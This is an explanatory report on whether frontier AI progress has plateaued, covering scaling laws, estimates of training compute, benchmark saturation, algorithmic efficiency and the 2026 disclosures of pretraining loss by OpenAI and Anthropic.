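# Whether frontier AI progress has reached a plateau in training compute, context length and inference-time reasoning

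## What is being scaled, and what would count as a plateau?

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text from large amounts of writing and code. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. "Frontier models" are the most capable of these models at any given time. Developers have improved them by using more computation during training, longer inputs and, more recently, more computation while a model works on a problem. In late 2024, news headlines said that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains. People have argued about this ever since, often without addressing the same question, because they mean different things by "plateau".

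### How a model learns and answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over text it did not see in training, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

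Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole training run. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

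Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from solving problems reliably. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and training makes the behavior that led to the reward more likely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and RL as one of several ways to draw them out. He calls this a simplified view, since newer methods blur the line between the stages.

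One ability that developers have drawn out in this way is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps serve as scratch paper. Reasoning models are those that developers have trained, largely through RL, to write long chains of thought. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024. Chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss, so the loss cannot be a complete measure of ability.

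Longer chains use more inference-time compute, the computation spent while a model works on a task. Writing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the model's parameters aren't being updated. A chain of 10,000 tokens from a model of Chinchilla's size would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting the extra compute that long inputs require. About 420 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run did, and a popular service reaches that number quickly.

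The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. It has to hold the documents a user supplies, the conversation so far and the chain of thought. Long windows need a lot of computation because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating that work, the model keeps a cache of intermediate results, which grows in proportion to the length of the text until it takes up most of the memory. A model's effective context length, the length up to which it still uses the material reliably, can be much shorter than the advertised window.

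### The scaling law

Developers spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run partly because they can predict its result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They fitted this formula to the losses:

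L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because a sentence often has several equally reasonable continuations. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The published fit gave E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406, B ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

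With a fixed budget, a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on, because D = C/6N. One penalty falls while the other rises, and somewhere between the extremes lies the best size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra: put C/6N in place of D, set the derivative with respect to N to zero, and the best N turns out to grow as C^(β/(α+β)). The best D then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Put both back into the formula and the two penalties shrink at the same rate:

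L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss above the floor scales as compute to the power of about −0.155. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of that loss, because 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, and so on.

The 30% figure roughly holds up when the formula is fitted again. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Rounding in the original paper had made the error worse. The corrected exponents give about 34% per tenfold increase. The estimate of the floor, E, is less reliable. The corrected E is 1.82, which puts Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor, while the original fit puts it about 0.23 above. The two fits use much the same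 experiments, yet their estimates of how much improvement remained differ by almost a third. OpenAI likewise says that it does not know the floor for its own data.

Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla is 0.157 above the floor. Ten times the compute reduces that gap to 0.104, a hundred times to 0.069, and a thousand times to 0.046. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, these gaps form a straight line, with no point at which scaling stops working. On ordinary axes, the same curve drops steeply and then runs nearly flat, and most people who saw it would say that progress had ended. To remove the same fraction of the remaining gap every year, a developer has to multiply compute by the same factor every year, which means exponential growth. Halving the gap takes roughly 50 times the compute on the corrected fit and nearly 90 times on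 the original one.

The formula describes one combination of training methods and data. Better methods or data lower the whole curve, so a developer reaches the same loss with less compute. This saving is called algorithmic efficiency. Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for their training budget. That takes about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained its small LLaMA-3 8B on nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run once millions of people use it. A new model with fewer parameters than its predecessor may well have used more training compute.

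### Three claims in one word

"AI has reached a plateau" can mean that the inputs (training compute, context length and reasoning time) have stopped growing, or that each additional unit of input returns less than the one before. It can also mean that capabilities have stopped rising, which is how most listeners understand it. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

| Situation | Have inputs stopped growing? | Does each extra unit return less? | Have capabilities stopped rising? |
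|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows tenfold with each model, methods unchanged | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 in 2025, with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 | Yes, in pretraining | No, cheaper routes to performance had appeared | No |
| Larger models on the "hindsight neglect" test | No | In loss, only as the formula predicts | Yes, on that test |

The top row shows ordinary scaling. Returns per unit of compute have diminished from the beginning, including the years when models improved fastest, so diminishing returns are not evidence that anything has changed. It would be evidence of a change if the loss fell by clearly less than the formula predicts for the compute used.

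GPT-5 did the most to confuse the debate, because it was more capable than earlier models but looked like the end of scaling. It could finish programming tasks that take people about three hours, against 40 minutes for o1 eight months earlier. But it used less compute for pretraining than GPT-4.5, by the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025), whereas each earlier GPT release had used around a hundred times the compute of the one before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks began to climb faster in early 2024, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes the irony that talk of a wall in pretraining dates from about the same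 time.

Hindsight neglect is a small, unusual example of the opposite combination, in which performance on a task gets worse as training compute grows and loss falls. The test asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples in the prompt, bets with good odds won and bets with bad odds lost, but the question then presents a bet whose outcome went against the odds. Small models guess at random. Larger ones learn the wrong lesson from the examples, and past about 10²² FLOP of training they did worse than chance in the results that van Duijn and colleagues reproduce. Performance on most tasks does improve with scale, but a falling loss doesn't guarantee that any particular ability will improve, and someone who tracked only compute and loss would have missed this failure.

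### Why a plateau is hard to see

A flattening chart of test scores, the usual evidence for a plateau in capabilities, can appear even while models keep improving. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a maximum score, so once models answer nearly all of them correctly, the score has almost no room to rise. This is called benchmark saturation.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the process on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The last two gains look like stagnation mostly because scores were approaching the test's realistic maximum, which is near 93% since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. A harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, replaced it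 in early 2025, and the best score rose from 13.4% then to 44.7% by April 2026. The two sets of results can't be joined into one trend because there is no way to convert points on one test into points on the other. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that benchmarks in general have this problem, since each replacement breaks the long trend line needed to see a slowdown.

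A test can also become saturated when its scale has no maximum score. The nonprofit METR uses such a scale, measuring models by how long the tasks they can complete take human programmers. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few harder ones to determine its limit. METR's estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. A test in that condition cannot detect either a plateau or an acceleration.

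Scores can mislead in the other direction by jumping. Suppose a ten-step task counts as solved only if every step is right. At 50% reliability per step, a model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it succeeds about a third of the time, and at 99% about nine times in ten. Steady improvement in the steps therefore looks like almost no progress, then a leap, then a plateau. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of scoring, and that the jumps disappear under a smoother measure.

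Many technologies follow an S-curve, with growth that is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a limit. The early part of a standard S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential it started on, a gap that the noise in most AI measurements would hide. Years of exponential growth therefore don't show whether a ceiling is close, or whether there is one at all. A visible slowdown is also less conclusive than it seems, because a new method can begin its own S-curve as an old one flattens. Someone who watched only pretraining between 2023 and 2025 would have seen the flattening but missed the reasoning models.

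Outsiders also see only what companies release, which lags behind what they have. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal research. Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, as co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Three of those models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, had been about 1.7 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from public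 models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Anthropic redacted much of the study, so others cannot fully check it. The lag could equally hide a slowdown, because a company has no duty to publish disappointing results from its newest model.

The hardest part of identifying a plateau is measuring capability, because nobody has found a unit for it. A temperature rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, but going from 40% to 50% on a test may be a smaller or larger advance than going from 80% to 90%. Pretraining loss has exact units, but it measures prediction, and no one knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI expects that as loss nears its floor, it will fall more slowly while each small drop brings a larger gain in intelligence. If that is right, ability could accelerate while the loss curve flattens.

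Even the best summary measures of AI progress show it following different shapes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, rises in roughly straight lines, while METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rises exponentially, although the two cover many of the same models. According to Lee's figures, the time horizon doubled from about six hours to twelve in the two months between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. That is as much progress in hours as in the whole previous history of AI, but only one of about fourteen doublings since GPT-2. The data don't establish which interpretation is correct.

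It is far easier to test whether capabilities have stopped rising than whether they are rising more slowly. Any scale that ranks models correctly will show whether new models beat old ones, provided the tests are hard enough. Whether the gains are shrinking depends on the size of the intervals on the scale, which its designers chose. Inputs don't have this problem because they are measured in FLOP, tokens and dollars, which anyone with access to the records can count.

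## Is the compute used to train frontier models still growing?

The leading companies' total computing power is still growing very fast, roughly fourfold a year at OpenAI. The compute used to train each model they release has grown much more slowly, at least for the best-performing models. Almost every figure in this debate is an outsider's estimate, because most companies that train frontier models don't publish how much compute they use. In December 2026, Anthropic said that the estimates for its own models had typically been too high.

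### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, outsiders can estimate its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those count. If the developer doesn't publish these figures, outsiders can instead multiply the number of chips, the length of the training run, each chip's top speed, and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chips actually reach. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

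GPT-4 makes a good worked example. Leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied point to around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days, Transformer reports. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds. With utilisation at one third:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 × 10⁶ × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The one-third utilisation figure is a guess. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining on a newer chip, and at 15% the estimate of GPT-4's training compute would be just under 10²⁵ operations. They assumed even lower utilisation for RL, where the chips spend much of their time generating text. Many chips also perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so guessing the wrong number format can by itself put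 an outsider's estimate off by a factor of two.

### The fivefold trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and an increase of about 10,000 times in all. This trend line, the best known, follows the five largest models at any given time. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

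Developers increased training compute by running more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth after 2018, but it is hard to keep lengthening runs because a developer that starts a year-long run is stuck with the methods it had on the first day. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, pointed out in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the faster methods improve, the more a developer loses by committing to a long run. Redwood therefore expected growth to slow to about 3.5x a year, which is the growth in spending (about 2.6x a year) multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar (about 1.35x), assuming runs get no longer.

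The record since GPT-4 looks closer to Redwood's forecast than to the long-run trend. Grok 4 used about 24 times the compute estimated above for GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, a growth rate of just under 4x a year. Epoch AI lists no larger training run after it. If there was none by autumn 2026, growth since GPT-4 falls to about 2.5x a year. That is very uncertain, because a developer could easily have trained a larger model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its compute. But an average that goes back to 2020 would also be slow to show a recent change.

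### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

The clearest break in the pattern came in 2025. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. No single cluster available to OpenAI was big enough, so the company had to spread the run over several, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained in remarks quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. GPT-5, released in August, very probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept increasing compute a hundredfold between whole-numbered versions, GPT-5 would have needed on the order of 10²⁷ FLOP.

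OpenAI did not have enough chips to spare for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would take at least 200,000. It would have tied up roughly half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them to answer users' questions and test new ideas. Josh You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible." The old schedule of hundredfold increases in training compute was always going to be hard to keep. An increase of that size every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold every year, and even one every three years requires nearly fivefold annual growth.

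OpenAI had also found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the newer reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the benchmark.

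OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to a lack of time. Training a large model with RL is slow and expensive. The new methods also needed a lot of testing, and OpenAI had not yet collected enough good material for the later stages of training. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI built a smaller model that it could finish by summer.

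The cost of serving a large model probably also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. By Lockwood's comparison, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. A model that expensive is a poor default for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI isn't sure that serving costs drove the decision, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller, cheaper one (distillation).

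None of these reasons was likely to last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing as much as tenfold every four months, a rate at which it would soon match pretraining compute and lose its cost advantage. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Larger base models returned in 2026. That spring, Anthropic introduced Mythos, and OpenAI was preparing a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, called "a new pre-train". Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes both as belonging to a new, larger class but gives no compute figure for either.

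### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used considerably less, he wrote, and public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes RL and other later training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

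Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is low for 2026, at less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. If training compute had grown 5x a year since GPT-4, a leading model in early 2026 would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 26 times the ceiling. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run is also cheap by industry standards. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, it takes about 80 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, which costs $120 million to $240 million at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

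Most of Anthropic's models could fall under the line even if the largest did not, because Anthropic also releases small models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates undisclosed model sizes from hardware and prices, made this point in reply to backslashN. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶, and takes 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for Fable 5.0. But he halved his guess for the training compute of the Opus 4 models, Anthropic's next size down, from what 50,000 H100 chips could supply in a training run to what 25,000 could. He also lowered his guess for the number of parameters these models use on each token from 650 billion to about 450 billion.

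Nesov's revision shows how one wrong assumption can affect the rest of an estimate. An analyst who works back from a model's price has to assume a profit margin, a utilisation rate and a number format. Several combinations of these can give a consistent answer, and Kaplan's ceiling ruled out the one Nesov had been using.

Overestimates of the compute used to train Claude models have a limited effect on Epoch AI's trend line. Its older points, such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla, come from published model sizes and token counts, and Grok 4, at the top, is not an Anthropic model. Any points for Claude models need to be lowered. Others may need lowering too if outsiders have overestimated OpenAI's and Google's compute in the same way, but nobody outside those companies knows whether that has happened.

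The 5x-a-year trend describes growth in training compute for the largest models, but many people read it as growth for the best models. The disclosure casts more doubt on that reading, although the two growth rates had diverged well before Kaplan wrote. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have given a factor of 56. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used well over three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Kaplan's figure suggests that much the same was true of many leading models in 2026.

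People who want to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips worry that a frontier model may need little compute. backslashN argues that if so, a developer could train one on a cluster too small for the monitors to notice.

The next jump in pretraining compute may be close. You (2025) estimated that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear before 2027. Nesov expects one of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from Anthropic, which has put off a large pretraining run until January 2027. He had previously expected four times as much compute.

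### Compute per model and compute per company

Total computing power has followed a very different path from training compute. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over several years, reporting about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use because the chips also improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a 17-fold increase in two years. Over the same period, OpenAI's flagship model went from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the compute used to train the flagship fell for a while.

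| What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | Since 2020 | About 5x a year |
| Compute of most state-of-the-art models | GPT-4 to September 2025 | Less than 3x in total |
| OpenAI's total computing power | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | About 17x in total, or 4x a year |
| Computing power of the largest single data center | Since August 2024 | Doubling every 7 months, or 3.3x a year |
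| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5x a year |

All of these are Epoch AI's estimates. The data-center figure comes from its research page *AI scaling*.

Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.7 million. If all of them worked on one training run at 35% utilisation, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. This isn't possible in practice, because the chips are spread across many sites and most are busy with other work, but the comparison shows roughly how small a Claude training run is relative to the company's computing capacity.

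OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving its products and research and development (R&D), and final training runs are a small part of the R&D half. In 2024, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, out of $5 billion that the company spent on R&D compute. The remainder paid for work such as trial runs, synthetic training data and models that were never released. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu went through the stock-market filings of two smaller Chinese developers. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, against just under 10% at OpenAI. Their share of actual operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does.

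A new model can take more compute to develop than its predecessor even if its training run did not, because development also includes experiments. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The chip shortage of 2025 can no longer explain small training runs by itself. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, eight times as many as were used to train Grok 4. If a company with access to a site like that doesn't train a much larger model, it presumably expects to get more from using the chips in other ways.

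The leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that this share will rise a lot within a few years, after which their compute could grow little faster than chip production. Power, chips and money also limit growth.

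### Getting more from the same compute

Capability kept rising on modest training runs because the methods improved. Algorithmic efficiency is usually expressed as a multiplier, so a new method that reaches the old result with a third of the compute is worth 3x. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by all the efficiency gains since some starting date. It is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result.

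An older Epoch AI estimate, based on pretraining loss, put the gain in compute efficiency at about 3x a year. Pretraining loss leaves out the later stages of training, so Redwood Research guessed 4.5x a year for practical tasks such as programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, about 6x a year. It rates model capability and benchmark difficulty on one common scale, so even models that never took the same tests can be compared by how much compute they needed to reach a given capability.

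In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out by experiment where the gains came from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of training text that represented the state of the art. They then trained many small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 design with 2025 text. Because loss depends on the text, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text gave a 12.0x gain over the whole period and better model design gave 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent.

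In 2019 the standard public collection of training text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were filtering scrapes of the whole internet with classifiers, small models that predict which pages will help a language model learn. This change plausibly helped a lot.

It is much less clear how far the result applies to frontier models. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is ten million times smaller than 10²⁶. Patel and Han think that careful selection of text matters more for small models than for large ones, because small models have little capacity to waste, while large ones need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. They also think their measure understates the value of model design. A lot of design work went into making very large runs possible by keeping training stable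 and fitting it into memory, and an experiment on tiny models can't detect that benefit.

Multiplied together, 12.0x and 3.7x make about 44x in six years, or only 1.9x a year, compared with the sixfold annual rate estimated by Ho and colleagues. Part of the gap is because Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods, leaving out RL, which produced many of the largest recent gains. But the gap is wide enough that sixfold is not a settled constant.

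Estimates of effective compute depend heavily on the assumed yearly gain from better training methods. A Claude model from March 2026 that used the full 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 4.8 times GPT-4's training compute. With sixfold gains each year for three years, it would have about 1,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. At 1.9x a year, it would have only about 30 times as much. In either case, better methods would contribute more than additional compute, and the model would be well ahead of GPT-4 even though its training run would look unremarkable on a chart of compute.

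Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share of overall progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. The figures above are roughly consistent with that range. With efficiency gains of 6x and compute growth of 2.5x a year, efficiency accounts for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

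Some apparent efficiency gains may come from compute used to train a different model. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from the larger run, and it isn't obvious whether its compute total should include that run. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's recent Opus models learned partly from Mythos in this way. If so, the Opus model's modest training compute depended on Mythos's much larger run.

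Finding better methods also takes compute. Developers test ideas in many small runs before a large one, and those tests are a big part of the 90% of R&D spending that doesn't go into released models. Kaplan reports that most of his company's models needed little compute, but in the same article he still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

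## Did pretraining stall, and has it recovered?

Pretraining stalled at OpenAI for almost three years after GPT-4. With one exception, the models it released in that time had pretraining losses barely lower than GPT-4's. In 2026 its losses began to fall quickly. Anthropic's losses show no comparable stall. Outsiders learned this only in November and December 2026, when both companies published figures that AI developers normally keep secret. People still disagree about what caused OpenAI's recovery and whether it will last.

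### The reports of late 2024

In 2024 the leading companies released strong small and mid-sized models but few large ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, reports that Google hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year earlier. Anthropic had promised the large Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024, then deleted the date from its website. The mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Anthropic's previous top model on several benchmarks, and Google described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as roughly level with Ultra.

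Bloomberg and The Information reported that the large training runs had disappointed the companies behind them. According to Bloomberg, the next Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations, and Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI intended as GPT-4's successor, was better than earlier models but improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

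SemiAnalysis rejected these reports. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as much as its scale implied, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers during training. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one, it had little commercial reason to sell the large one.

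Understanding AI pointed out that both accounts could be true. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and held it back. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription, so it clearly expected some customers to pay a lot for quality. A company with a dramatically better model would have sold it at whatever price covered the cost. This was a good inference from thin evidence, and it was soon tested when OpenAI began selling Orion.

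The idea that pretraining had hit a wall got much of its credibility from Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and led its research through GPT-4. In 2023 he said that plenty of training data was left, but in November 2024 he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet.

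In the scaling law, the term B/D^β depends only on the amount of training text, D. If D stops growing, a larger model cannot reduce that term. In the corrected fit, it makes up about half of the 0.157 by which Chinchilla's loss exceeds the floor, so a developer limited to Chinchilla's text could have removed at most the other half, however much compute it used. But the formula assumes text of fixed quality. Better text can lower the loss without increasing D, so a fixed supply of web pages does not by itself determine when pretraining gains will end.

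OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that day that it would not "crush benchmarks". It cost far more than GPT-4o, and on many tests it scored below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 and o1 a score of 142.5. People who already believed that pretraining had stalled saw GPT-4.5 as proof. Its defenders could answer that the comparison was unfair, since o1 had gone through the new reinforcement learning and GPT-4.5 had not.

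### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to 2026

Benchmarks could not settle that argument because they mix the effects of pretraining with those of later training. Pretraining loss separates the two effects. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to one that was still internal. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of their training.

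Hard-to-predict tokens add much more to a loss than easy ones. A closing bracket that the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a function name it gave 1% adds 4.6. Code has many easy tokens, which helps explain why the losses in the table are so much lower than Chinchilla's.

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Equally likely tokens with the same uncertainty |
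|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI's 2026 model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

OpenAI gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model, and Microsoft published its own figure. The values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 are those Kaplan used in his reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI doesn't name the mathematics model in its text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, guesses from the chart's labels that it is GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. The separate internal model on the chart has an even lower loss. OpenAI expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70,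 a range it says is still ahead.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, very likely because OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or on closely related ones, so the 13 points on the chart are not 13 separate attempts to improve pretraining. The newsletter thezvi notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar loss to GPT-4, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Much of the flat stretch reflects OpenAI reusing pretrained models, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had trained a better one every year.

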